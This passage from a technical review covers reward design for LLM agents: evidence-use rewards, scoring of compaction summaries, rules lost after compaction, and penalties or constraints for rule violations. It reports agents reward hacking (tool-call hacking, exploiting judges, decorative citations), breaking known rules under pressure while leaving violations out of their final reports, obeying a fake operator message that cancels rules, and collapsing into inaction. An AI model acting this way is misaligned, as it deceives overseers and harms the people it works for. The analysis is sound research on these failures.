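Training on both the evidence score and the answer reward consistently beat outcome-only training, by 4 to 7 points on LongBench v2 and 12 to 16 on RULER-QA. With the evidence score alone, the LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first but later fell, so the model still needed the reward for the answer.

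### Finding more evidence without using it better

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar signal in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, using agents that search Wikipedia over several steps. They built 14,000 questions, each divided into smaller questions with known supporting passages. A search earned credit when it raised the share of smaller questions for which the agent had found all the supporting passages. Repeating a search earned no credit. The credit went to the words of the search query that found the passages, and the rest of the run got only the usual outcome advantage.

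Across seven question-answering benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 54.34 on F1, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, compared with 51.25 for outcome-only training. A simpler signal, which only checked whether the search results contained the reference answer, reached about 53.5. It needed no evidence labels, but it can reward retrieving an unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer.

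Huang and colleagues then examined 1,200 separate questions with known evidence. The average share of evidence found rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while the number of searches barely changed. But among questions where the two agents had found the same share of evidence, the agent trained with evidence credit did not consistently answer better. That agent seems to have learned to search better, but not to use the results better. This comparison is only suggestive because the groups contained different questions.

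### Tool-call hacking and Proof-of-Use

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call it tool-call hacking when a policy earns high reward through well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They argue that search tools are especially vulnerable. If an agent ignores a calculator's output, the result is often visibly wrong, but ignoring a web page may not show in the result.

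Ma and colleagues trained a baseline agent with rewards for format and correct answers only. The agent made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens pages, though search results may often have been enough. To test more directly whether agents use what their tools return, they replaced the results of tool calls with the word "content". In their example, DeepResearcher, an older agent, wrote that it had found the information and moved on, while the agent trained with Proof-of-Use wrote that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool.

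Proof-of-Use gives every retrieved snippet an ID. After each tool call, the agent must start its reasoning by stating whether the result was helpful, and if so, which IDs it is relying on. The reward has three parts:

- Citation: each step scores +1 if the format is correct, the IDs exist, and the agent cites snippets exactly when it calls the result helpful. Otherwise it scores −1. The part is the average over the steps.
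- Sensitivity: the program picks one correctly cited step and changes the evidence. It then measures how the probability that the agent calls the result helpful changes.
- Answer: the score is a weighted mix of two judgments by GPT-4o-mini, which are whether the cited snippets support the answer and whether the answer is correct. Support has more weight early in training, and correctness has more as accuracy rises.

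The final reward is the average of the three, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

If the agent called a result helpful, the program replaces the cited snippets with unrelated text, and the probability of "helpful" should fall. The reward for a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 is 0.7. If the agent called the result unhelpful, the program replaces one snippet with a passage that a model wrote to sound relevant, and the probability of "helpful" should rise. The reward for a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 is 0.5. The test takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to finish a second run.

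This test scores the agent's verdict on the evidence but not its answer, so an agent can learn to recognise whether text is on topic, earn the full sensitivity reward, and still answer from memory. Using the made-up passage also rewards the agent for believing text that merely sounds relevant, which is a bad habit for an agent that reads the open web.

Another problem with the averaging is that a correct run with decorative citations can score higher than a wrong run that relied on its evidence. Suppose correctness has almost all the weight in the answer part, as it may late in training. A correct run with valid citations and a sensitivity score of 0.7 scores (1 + 0.7 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.90 overall. If its citations are decorative and its sensitivity score is 0, it still scores 0.67. A wrong run that relied on its evidence scores only 0.57.

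Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples from GPT-5 and then with this reward. On each of seven question-answering benchmarks, graded by a model judge, the trained model scored 4 to 11 points higher than the baseline with the same tools. For example, it scored 67.2 against 61.7 on HotpotQA and 34.1 against 26.5 on MuSiQue. Adding a useless tool also lowered its score less on biomedical questions, from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

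These results support the full method, including the GPT-5 examples, but are weaker evidence for each part. Training curves show that testing two steps per run instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result, and that training often collapsed without the check on whether the evidence supported the answer. Ma and colleagues didn't report how often altered evidence changed the final answers.

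MedAgent-R1 uses a gate to avoid the averaging problem. A small model checks each claim in the evidence summary against the passages it cites. If any claim scores below 0.7 for support, a correct answer earns nothing and the run is penalized. With four relevant searches, a run with a correct answer but an unsupported claim scores about −0.10, while a run with a wrong answer but well-supported claims scores about 0.60. This reverses the order in the Proof-of-Use example.

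The gate cut the share of unsupported claims to 4.7% without lowering accuracy. When Chen, Zhang and Cai removed only the gate and kept a bonus for support, the share was 12.8%. With no reward for support, it was 28.5%.

The agent could still game the check by citing many passages for each claim, since one supporting passage is enough. The reward therefore includes a small penalty for each search. Removing it raised the share of unsupported claims only from 4.7% to 5.8%, so over-citing was a minor problem in this experiment. A supported claim may also have nothing to do with how the agent reached its answer. Chen, Zhang and Cai acknowledge that their reward can't prevent this, although the 17-point drop with irrelevant passages suggests that the agent relied on its evidence.

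### ContextRL: choosing the context that supports an answer

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, train context use separately instead of scoring it in the agent's own runs. In their method, ContextRL, the model sees a question, its answer and two very similar contexts, and must choose the context that supports the answer.

For coding agents, the question is a bug report, the answer is the patch that fixed it, and each context is the record of an agent's run. Suppose two earlier runs both changed the export function, one to fix a missing last row and the other to fix wrongly formatted dates. Given a patch that corrects the loop, the model must pick the run about the missing row.

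Xu and colleagues searched 66,000 recorded runs for pairs that started from the same version of the code and changed the same function for different but related reasons. They hid the edits, since these would give away the answer. GPT-5.4 then rejected pairs whose two runs a model could tell apart by superficial clues, such as a large difference in length, which left 1,000 pairs.

The choice adds a second loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce, alongside ordinary GRPO:

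loss = −log σ(Δ)

Δ is the model's raw score for the correct option minus its score for the wrong one, and σ converts that difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 when the model has no preference (Δ = 0) and 0.13 when it prefers the correct option by 2. The method caps Δ so that easy pairs stop affecting training. The loss has a very small weight, and 0.005 works best for coding agents.

The table compares GRPO alone with GRPO plus ContextRL, using two 8-billion-parameter models. Klear-AgentForge had already been trained for coding, while Qwen3 is a general model.

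| Benchmark | Klear, GRPO | Klear, ContextRL | Qwen3, GRPO | Qwen3, ContextRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 28.0 | 30.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Lite (bug fixes) | 21.7 | 24.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 22.3 | 24.0 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 27.0 | 29.6 | 31.8 | 33.2 |
| Needle-in-a-Haystack (finding one fact) | 65.5 | 71.3 | 98.5 | 99.0 |

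ContextRL scored higher in all ten comparisons, but most gains are small. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Klear fixed 11 more bugs and Qwen3 four more, which could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues report average gains of 3.2 and 1.5 points. The second figure doesn't match their results, which average 1.3 points even if the longest LongBench documents count as a separate benchmark.

The results depended on how the models learned from the pairs. When Xu and colleagues used the same pairs in GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, Klear scored 27.6% on SWE-bench Verified, no better than it did without the pairs. Ordinary supervised training on the pairs before GRPO taught the models to choose well, but Klear's score fell to 6.4% and Qwen3's to 0%. Xu and colleagues think practising one-letter answers disrupted the models' ability to work over many steps.

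### Comparing the three signals

| Signal | Labels needed | How a policy could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with known evidence | The essential passages for every question | Find or list the right passages, then answer from memory. If only recall counts, list everything. |
| Sensitivity to altered evidence | None for the test itself, but a program or model must write the replacement text | Judge correctly whether text is on topic, then answer from memory |
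| Choice between contexts | Pairs of similar contexts, with an answer that only one of them supports | Use superficial clues, such as length or formatting |

Overlap scoring has the strongest experimental support, with gains in both long-document reading and search. Those experiments show better answers and searching, but they don't show that the model used what it found. Proof-of-Use reports gains for its whole method, not for sensitivity scoring alone, and its claim that the agent depends more on evidence rests mainly on examples and tool-use patterns. Only the MedAgent-R1 experiment measured how much accuracy fell when the evidence was replaced.

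A controlled comparison showed gains from ContextRL, but better use of context is only one possible explanation. Xu and colleagues argue that superficial clues can't be responsible, because the gains carried over to benchmarks without any constructed pairs. Their argument is reasonable, but they relied on filtering the pairs and didn't measure what clues remained.

For the export bug, a direct test would change the report to say that the fault appears in tables with an empty first column, then run the agent again. An agent that relies on the report should at least look in a different place. But a good agent might inspect the code, find that the altered report is wrong and make the original fix, and a reward for changing the answer would penalize that run. The test also needs a second full run, as counterfactual credit methods for single steps do. It is therefore more useful as an occasional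 check on a sample of runs, with a person or a strong judge reading the cases where the result didn't change.

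## Scoring the summaries an agent writes of its own history

An agent can't use evidence that has left its context window, so after compaction its knowledge of its earlier work depends largely on the summary it wrote to replace its history. Researchers disagree about whether that summary should earn its own reward.

### How compaction works

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, trained coding agents that had a fixed budget of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. In their method, published in July 2026, compaction works as follows:

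1. The agent works normally, and the context grows with every action and observation.
2. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of the budget remain, the program asks the agent for a summary. It should cover the task, the files the agent examined or changed, errors, decisions, unfinished work and the next step.
3. The same model writes the summary.
4. The program starts a new context that contains the system prompt, the summary and the last two steps word for word. It discards everything else.
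5. The agent continues. If the new context fills up too, the agent summarises that one, so the second summary is partly a summary of the first. This can happen up to three times in a run.

The coding agent from the export example can reread the export module after compaction. But in this setup the new context doesn't repeat the bug report, so the remark about the empty final column is lost unless the summary includes it. Some other methods also keep the task text.

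Li and colleagues found three common faults in poor summaries. Some misdiagnosed a failed test. Some recorded a temporary debugging change as the final fix. Others described the work as complete because the tests passed, although the agent had not met a stated requirement. In one run, the summary listed a database failure as current although a later test had succeeded. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed, and the run failed.

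One experiment measured how much the summary matters by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. On a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent solved 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, a range of 13 tasks. The summary instructions ask for important decisions and a next step, so the best summariser may have contributed ideas about the fix as well as preserving information.

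### CompactionRL: rewarding only the final result

Li and colleagues concluded that training should improve the summaries, but they argue that a hand-made measure of summary quality may miss details the agent will need later. Their method therefore gives summaries the same reward as the agent's actions, based only on whether the run solves the task.

Credit assignment is harder for summaries because a summary can affect the result only through the steps that follow it. CompactionRL uses PPO instead of GRPO because PPO's critic can set a different baseline for each summary that a run continues from. PPO also needs only one run per task, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest run in a group.

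PPO normally gives an action less credit the further it is from the final reward. Compaction disrupts this, because the trainer processes each segment of the run separately and places the final reward at the end of every one. A summary from early in the run would then seem to come just before the result. CompactionRL corrects for the missing distance:

corrected advantage = dᴺ × advantage within the segment

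Here d is the decay per token, slightly below 1, and N is the number of tokens the agent writes in all later segments. If d is 0.9999 and the agent writes 10,000 more tokens, the correction multiplies the advantage by about 0.37. This gives the final reward the right weight for its distance. The correction is approximate because it also shrinks the credit from the critic's predictions within the segment, which an exact calculation wouldn't do.

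CompactionRL also averages the training loss over tokens instead of segments. Summaries are much shorter than the work between them, so an average over segments would give each summary token far too much weight.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of two models solved, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion). Every version uses compaction during testing.

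| Version | Flash, SWE-bench Verified | Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Air, SWE-bench Verified | Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Trained without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| Trained with compaction, but not on the summaries | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Full CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

The full method improved on the original models by 4.9 to 6.7 points. Training on the summaries accounts for only part of this gain. On SWE-bench Verified, this training added 1.5 and 1.9 points, or three to four tasks, which could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, it added 7.8 and 4.5 points.

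The distance correction also mattered. Without it, the larger model scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.5% on Terminal-Bench. Without averaging over tokens, its scores were almost the same as before training.

The reward for the final result changed how the models wrote summaries. The summaries became longer and more detailed during training, but became shorter when the training loss excluded them. Claude Opus 5 rated summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5, and CompactionRL averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for the model trained without compaction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement may be very small.

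Scoring a summary by whether the run succeeds may reinforce bad summaries, because a coding agent can often make up for one by reading the files again and still succeed. No experiment has measured how often this happens.

### RECAP: rewarding summaries that leave behaviour unchanged

In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) argue that a single reward for the whole run is too indirect a signal. Their method adds a reward for the summary, based on the idea that after a good summary the agent should act as it would have with its full history.

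RECAP measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same choice. It is 0 if they are identical. It grows when the agent with the summary is likely to do something that it would rarely have done with the full history. For one choice, with probabilities p(v) given the summary and q(v) given the full history, the formula is:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) ÷ q(v))

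The sum covers every option v. Suppose the coding agent, given its full history, would test a table with an empty final column 80% of the time and an ordinary table 20% of the time. If the summary leaves out the remark about the empty column, these probabilities might become 10% and 90%, giving a divergence of 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.8) + 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.15. If the summary keeps the remark and the probabilities are 75% and 25%, the divergence is only about 0.01.

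A language model chooses one token at a time. The agent continues from its summary, and the same model then computes the probability of each token in that continuation given the old history instead of the summary. This gives two probabilities for every token without running the agent a second time. The comparison ends at the next compaction or the end of the run.

The total advantage is the ordinary GRPO advantage plus a small weight λ times a compaction advantage, which has two parts:

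- Every token of the summary gets the negative of the average divergence, compared with other runs of the same task.
- Every token the agent writes after the summary gets log(probability with the full history ÷ probability with the summary). This trains the agent to act, with only a summary, as it would with the full history, so the full-history model serves as a teacher.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token context on software tasks and on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions. The table shows what each part added, as percentages of tasks solved.

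| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Plus the reward for summaries | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Plus the training of later actions | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| Plus both (RECAP) | 62.8 | 51.1 |

RECAP beat the task reward alone by 4.6 points on search (about 7 of 150 questions) and 4.3 points on software (about 21 of 500 tasks). The reward for summaries had little effect by itself, lowering the search score by 1.5 points and raising the software score by 1.1. The gain came from combining it with the training of later actions.

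The software result also depends heavily on the weight λ. Jiang and colleagues chose 0.03 using a separate validation set, and this gave 51.1%. Weights of 0.1 and 0.3 gave 46.3% and 46.5%, slightly below the task reward alone, and a weight of 1 gave 49.8%. On the search questions, every weight they tried beat the task reward alone.

These results don't refute the argument for using only the final reward. RECAP's baseline was GRPO, which gives the same advantage to every part of a run. In Li and colleagues' tests, a similar GRPO method scored 4.6 points below CompactionRL on SWE-bench Verified. Some of RECAP's gain may therefore come from fixing a weakness that a critic and the distance correction would also fix. Nobody has compared the two methods directly, and Jiang and colleagues suggest combining their signal with PPO.

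A policy can also get the best possible score on RECAP's measure by ignoring its history. It then behaves the same with a full history, a good summary or an empty one, so the divergence is 0 for every summary. The teacher is the same model as the policy and changes with it, so it can't prevent this. The task reward should prevent a complete collapse, since an agent that ignores its history will fail most long tasks, but a partial loss of attention to early information would be harder to notice.

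No experiment has tested whether RECAP makes agents rely less on their history. When Jiang and colleagues trained only the later actions, summaries became 59% shorter on the search questions and 42% shorter on the software tasks, while accuracy rose slightly. The summaries may have become more efficient, or the agent may have depended on them less. A developer could check by deleting the summary in a sample of runs and measuring how far accuracy falls.

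Two other weaknesses follow from the method's design, though neither has been tested. A summary can score well by leading the agent to take steps that are likely with any history, such as running the tests again. The score also covers only the steps before the next compaction, so the first summary gets no credit for keeping a fact that the agent needs only later.

### SumOne: rebuilding hidden text from the summary

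RECAP scores a summary by its effect on one agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, instead trained a separate 2-billion-parameter summariser that any agent can use. Their reward doesn't require running the task. A program divides the old history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model then tries to rebuild the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that remains visible. A judge compares each attempt with the original:

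reward = average of (recall + precision) − 0.1 × (summary length ÷ maximum length)

Recall is the share of the hidden content that the model recovered, and precision is the share of its reconstruction that the original supports. The length penalty matters because a summary that copied the history would make reconstruction easy. Lowering its weight from 0.1 to 0.01 made the summaries unnecessarily long, and raising it to 0.2 or 0.5 made them lose useful information.

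The table shows how well an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B performed with different summaries. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the agent's memory | DeepSearchQA (web search) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| The agent's own summaries | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2B summariser, untrained | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 2B summariser, trained on a judge's score for the summary | 0.41 | 0.54 |
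| 2B summariser, trained on reconstruction (SumOne) | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Scoring summaries by reconstruction worked better than scoring them by a judge's direct opinion, with the same training data and amount of training. This fits the warning about hand-made quality scores, but it also shows that a separate reward for summaries can work if it tests what they preserve. SumOne cut the estimated cost of a task by about 75% compared with keeping the full history.

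The summariser is unlikely to learn a shorthand that only the reconstructing model understands, because it also beat self-written summaries on SWE-bench Verified with four other agent models. A more realistic problem is that the reward counts all hidden text equally, so a long, irrelevant tool output earns as much credit as an error message that the agent will need later.

### MaxIM: rewarding information about the answer

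A developer who knows what information the agent will need can reward summaries for keeping it. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a summariser that reads a scientific paper 500 tokens at a time and updates a memory of at most 500 tokens after each piece. A frozen model then answers multiple-choice questions using only the memory. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1/3.

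During training, a scoring model that has the answers gives two extra scores after each update:

prediction = log P(answer given the summary) − log P(answer given no summary)

grounding = log P(summary given the previous summary and the new text) − log P(summary given neither)

The prediction and grounding scores are both averages per token. If the summary raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.25 to 0.75, the prediction score is log 3, or about 1.1. But the summariser could also raise that probability by inventing a plausible claim that points to the right answer. The grounding score counters this, because the text doesn't make an invented claim more likely.

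The average test score was 54.4% with the task reward alone, 51.5% with only the prediction score added, and 66.4% with both scores added. With the two extra scores and no task reward, it was 50.3%. Jeong and colleagues also measured invention directly, with mixed results. When the summariser tracked what users wanted in long conversations, 6.5% of the claims in its summaries contradicted the source with the prediction score only, and 4.3% with both. On scientific papers, the rates were 0.6% and 1.1%, so fewer inventions can't explain the higher test score there. The summariser trained with both scores did include more supported claims in its summaries, averaging 54.0 compared with 49.9.

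An agent can also raise its grounding score by copying phrases from the latest text, whether or not they matter. Training on the extra scores alone gave some support for this concern. It produced the most supported claims, 63.4 per summary, but GPT-4.1 judged those summaries more useful than the untrained model's only 47.0% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the full method.

Much of MaxIM's gain also depends on when the extra scores fade out. The best schedule kept their weight constant until 45% of the way through training and reduced it to 0 by the 60% mark. Keeping the weight constant throughout gave 57.1%, and two other schedules gave about 61%. The process scores in the video-editing experiment also worked best when they faded out.

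### MEMENTO: a screen that gates the whole reward

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about whole books with at most about 20,000 tokens in its context. The agent searches the book and decides for itself when to write a note. When its context fills up, only the task and the saved notes carry over. The reward has four parts:

R = aF + F × (Y + bM + c[1 − (Y − p)²])

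- F is 1 if the answer has the right format and passes a screen for reward hacking, and 0 otherwise.
- Y is 1 if the answer is correct.
- M is 1 if the notes follow a set of rules.
- p is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

The weights a, b and c control how much each part counts. The last part rewards the agent for reporting its confidence honestly. If the agent is 90% confident, the term in square brackets is 0.99 for a correct answer and 0.19 for a wrong one.

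F multiplies everything else, so an answer that fails the screen earns nothing, however good its notes are. Zhang and colleagues added the screen after the policy repeatedly exploited the judge in early experiments. The screen rejects answers that are hedged, ambiguous or too long, or that contain special tokens. They tightened the length limit after another case of hacking in a later training run.

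The rules require at least one note in every context window except the last and fewer than five in total. No note may come first in its window or directly after another note, and no two notes may share more than 80% of their words. The rules check the timing and variety of notes but not whether they are true. In a published example, the agent had to find out where a character in a novel travelled after his health improved. It recorded in a note that it had verified New York as the answer, but the correct answer was Paris. The agent had given New York low confidence, so it went back to an earlier note and only then found Paris.

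MEMENTO also reports a degenerate solution. When Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it almost stopped compacting within 20 training steps and never resumed. The model rarely produced useful notes, so training had little good behaviour to reinforce, and avoiding compaction was easier. Read literally, the rules also don't require a note in a run that fits into one window, so the agent may still have received the bonus for notes.

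Zhang and colleagues solved this by first fine-tuning the model on about 6,000 example runs with well-placed notes. Accuracy after reinforcement learning was 66.3%, compared with 57.5% without the examples. When the agent could also retry answers with low confidence, the original model scored 36.9% and the fully trained one 67.8%, a gain from the examples and reinforcement learning combined. They didn't test the reward without the rules for notes, so it's unknown how much those rules contributed.

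### When a summary loses a rule

A summary can preserve everything the agent needs for its task and still drop a rule it must follow. In *Governance Decay* (June 2026), Chen tested this with seven models and nine kinds of rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company or a spending limit of $100. Each run began with the rule, continued with harmless work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call.

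When the full context included the rule, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs on average, and two of them did so in 59%. In a separate test of repeated compaction, the rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

The agent broke the rule because the summary left it out, not merely because the context was long. It never broke the rule when a judge found that the summary still contained it, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. These figures include tests in which Chen deliberately tried to push the rule out of the summary. In another test, with GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to 0%.

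Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points but violations of general safety rules by only 6, because models often refuse clearly harmful requests even without a rule. After compaction, the coding agent might still refuse to delete customer data, but it couldn't guess that its employer had told it not to touch the release branch.

Shorter summaries were also more likely to omit the rule. When Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. A reward that penalises length could therefore train a summariser to drop rules, although Chen trained no models and so didn't test this.

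None of the rewards for summaries seems well suited to preventing the loss of rules. If a rule doesn't affect whether the agent completes the task, the final reward is the same with or without it. RECAP's divergence reveals the loss only if the agent has a reason to break the rule before the next compaction. A 47-token rule is about 0.3% of a 16,000-token history, so omitting it barely affects SumOne's reconstruction score. MaxIM would have to include questions about the rule to detect its loss. These conclusions are inferred from how each reward works, since none of the training experiments measured whether rules survived.

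Chen's solution needs no training. The program stores the rules outside the summary and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens to the context. It didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in the ordinary context.

The method works only for rules that someone has written down clearly enough to copy. It also can't stop an agent from believing that a rule no longer applies. When a recent fake operator message cancelled the stored rules, violations rose to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine rule changes need a separate channel that text in the agent's context can't imitate.

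## Penalising broken rules and wasted resources

An agent may still break a rule that survives compaction. Whether it follows the rule depends partly on training, and training that rewards only outcomes can teach it not to. In Li and Shi's main example, an agent phones companies on behalf of customers. It may resolve a billing dispute and earn full reward even if it calls outside business hours, phones someone who has asked not to be contacted or skips a required identity check. Such shortcuts often help it succeed faster.

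Agents also break rules they know. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gives 12 open models realistic work tasks that can be completed only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's approval or a customer's consent. An internal document states the rule. A program prompts the agent to finish the task, and does so again whenever it stops early. This pressure led to more violations. Almost all of them came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output, and in most of the runs that a judge examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The agents' final reports often left out the violation. The pressure here came from prompts, but rewarding only finished tasks pushes agents in the same direction.

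### A penalty on the offending action

Li and Shi's method, published in July 2026, adds a rule engine to training. This program checks the agent's next action against fixed rules, given the current state of the environment. If the action breaks a rule, its tokens receive a penalty, −λ. An action that meets an outstanding requirement, such as looking up a record before changing it, receives a credit, +β. The outcome reward still applies to the whole run.

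If the coding agent deletes customer data at turn 12 and fixes the export bug at turn 40, the outcome score reinforces every action in the run, including the deletion. The penalty applies only to the deletion, so it counteracts the reward for that action without discouraging the repair.

As with Li and Shi's step credits, the trainer normalises the penalties separately from the outcome score, which could otherwise outweigh them because violations affect only a few tokens. On a chain of file-handling tasks, training needed about twice as many runs to reach the target success rate when Li and Shi added the penalties and credits to each run's total instead of attaching them to actions.

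On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, the penalty made nearly every run free of violations. Success stayed high, and the agent took about as many actions as before. Li and Shi then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where the agent uses a real command line and the engine flags destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Across five random seeds, the agent averaged 0.66 violations per run with the penalty and 3.71 with outcome-only training. Its success rate was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The penalised agent also issued about 13 useful commands per run, compared with about 4 for the outcome-only agent, so it hadn't simply become passive.

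Success was so low in this experiment that breaking a rule would rarely have gained the model anything. When violations regularly lead to success, the outcome reward works against the penalty. Li and Shi haven't yet tested a highly capable model, so how well the penalty works under that conflict remains an open question.

### The inaction trap

A penalty without an outcome reward teaches the agent to do nothing. Suppose four attempts to fix the export bug all fail. One stops immediately, two break one rule each and the last breaks two. Their penalties are 0, −1, −1 and −2, so the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the update reinforces only the run that stopped immediately.

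Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on theorem proving with only a penalty for each step that caused an error, and success fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. When they added a credit for good steps, success collapsed on two seeds and reached 100% on the third. Three reward schemes that contained only credits kept working on every seed.

The same problem appeared in airline customer service. One general rule required the agent to confirm before making risky tool calls. Following this rule did little to make a run successful, and the easiest way to follow it was to make no risky calls. The policy collapsed within a few updates.

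From these failures Li and Shi draw four design rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to shape how the agent acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative, so that the agent learns what to do instead.
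4. Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the compliant action and can't fake it. Li and Shi start training with a few scripted demonstrations, and fade out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably complies.

The fourth rule has the clearest evidence. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The model never tried the right sequence, so it never earned credit, and every method that relied on reward alone had a 0% success rate. A single demonstration raised success to 100% on new versions of the task.

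Replacing the rule engine with a model judge also worked badly. On customer-service tasks, Li and Shi used a copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy as the judge. It caught every real violation, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Violations averaged 0.94 per run with the judge and 0.38 with the rule engine. The success rate was 0% with the judge and averaged 33% with the engine, though the spread suggests that one of the three seeds succeeded and two failed completely.

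The third rule brings back the problem of bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly. In a bug-fixing experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward included credits for running tests and making edits. By the end of training, the agents from the two seeds averaged 7.6 and 12.9 test runs per attempt but still fixed essentially no bugs. Li and Shi acknowledge that the credit for running tests partly caused the increase.

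Rules also can't specify what the customer wants. In the airline tasks, Li and Shi wrote checks based on the airline's own policy, such as a ban on changing basic-economy bookings. Training with these checks avoided the collapse but reached a final training reward of 0.35, compared with 0.50 for outcome-only training. The remaining difficulty was choosing the right change among the permitted ones, and a rule for that would amount to giving the agent the answer.

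### Turning a limit into an adjustable price

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess how large it should be. A constrained formulation starts from the limit instead:

maximise the average reward R, subject to average cost C ≤ d

Here C could be the number of violations in a run and d the highest acceptable average. To train on this, the method gives each run the reward R − λC. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and the program adjusts it after each batch of runs:

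new λ = λ + η × (average cost in the batch − d)

The step size η sets how fast the price moves. The price can't fall below 0, and most methods also set a ceiling.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 violations per run, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0.4. A run that fixes the bug but breaks one rule gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

- In the first batch, runs average 0.9 violations. The multiplier becomes 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8, and the same run now earns only 0.2.
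- In the second batch, the average falls to 0.04, which is under the limit. The multiplier becomes 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.1) = 0.77, and the run earns 0.23.

The penalty weight λ rises much faster than it falls. Since the average can't go below 0, each update can lower λ by at most 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so it would take at least 16 perfect batches to bring it from 0.8 back to 0. After an early burst of violations, the policy can therefore face a heavy penalty for a long time, which makes it more likely to do nothing.

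The method also depends on accurately measuring what it limits. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. The model that estimated these rates overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so even a policy that never refused would have appeared to exceed the limit. The penalty for refusing therefore kept rising, although a separate judge put the real refusal rate at about 2%. On adversarial test prompts, the trained model gave harmful help 7.6% of the time, only slightly less than the 8.9% without the limits. After Han corrected the estimates with a few hundred labelled responses, harmful help fell to 4.8%.

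Ordinary GRPO can also cancel the multiplier, just as it cancels the size of a small partial credit when every run fails. When Han kept the division by the standard deviation, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without changing the policy, and the rate of harmful help was 10.2%. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by normalising reward and cost separately, then applying the multiplier. Han's 4.8% came from this version.

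### Why an average limit doesn't protect a single run

A limit on an average across runs can still allow a single run to do serious harm. If the limit is an average of 0.1 deletions per run, then out of 100 runs, ten can each delete one customer's record, or one can delete ten.

A multiplier can make the remaining breaches worse. In one comparison using simulated environments, from *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier lowered the share of episodes that went over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%. But the excess cost per episode, averaged over all episodes, rose from 1.56 to 2.23. That works out to an average overrun, among the episodes that went over budget, of about 7 without the multiplier and 12 with it.

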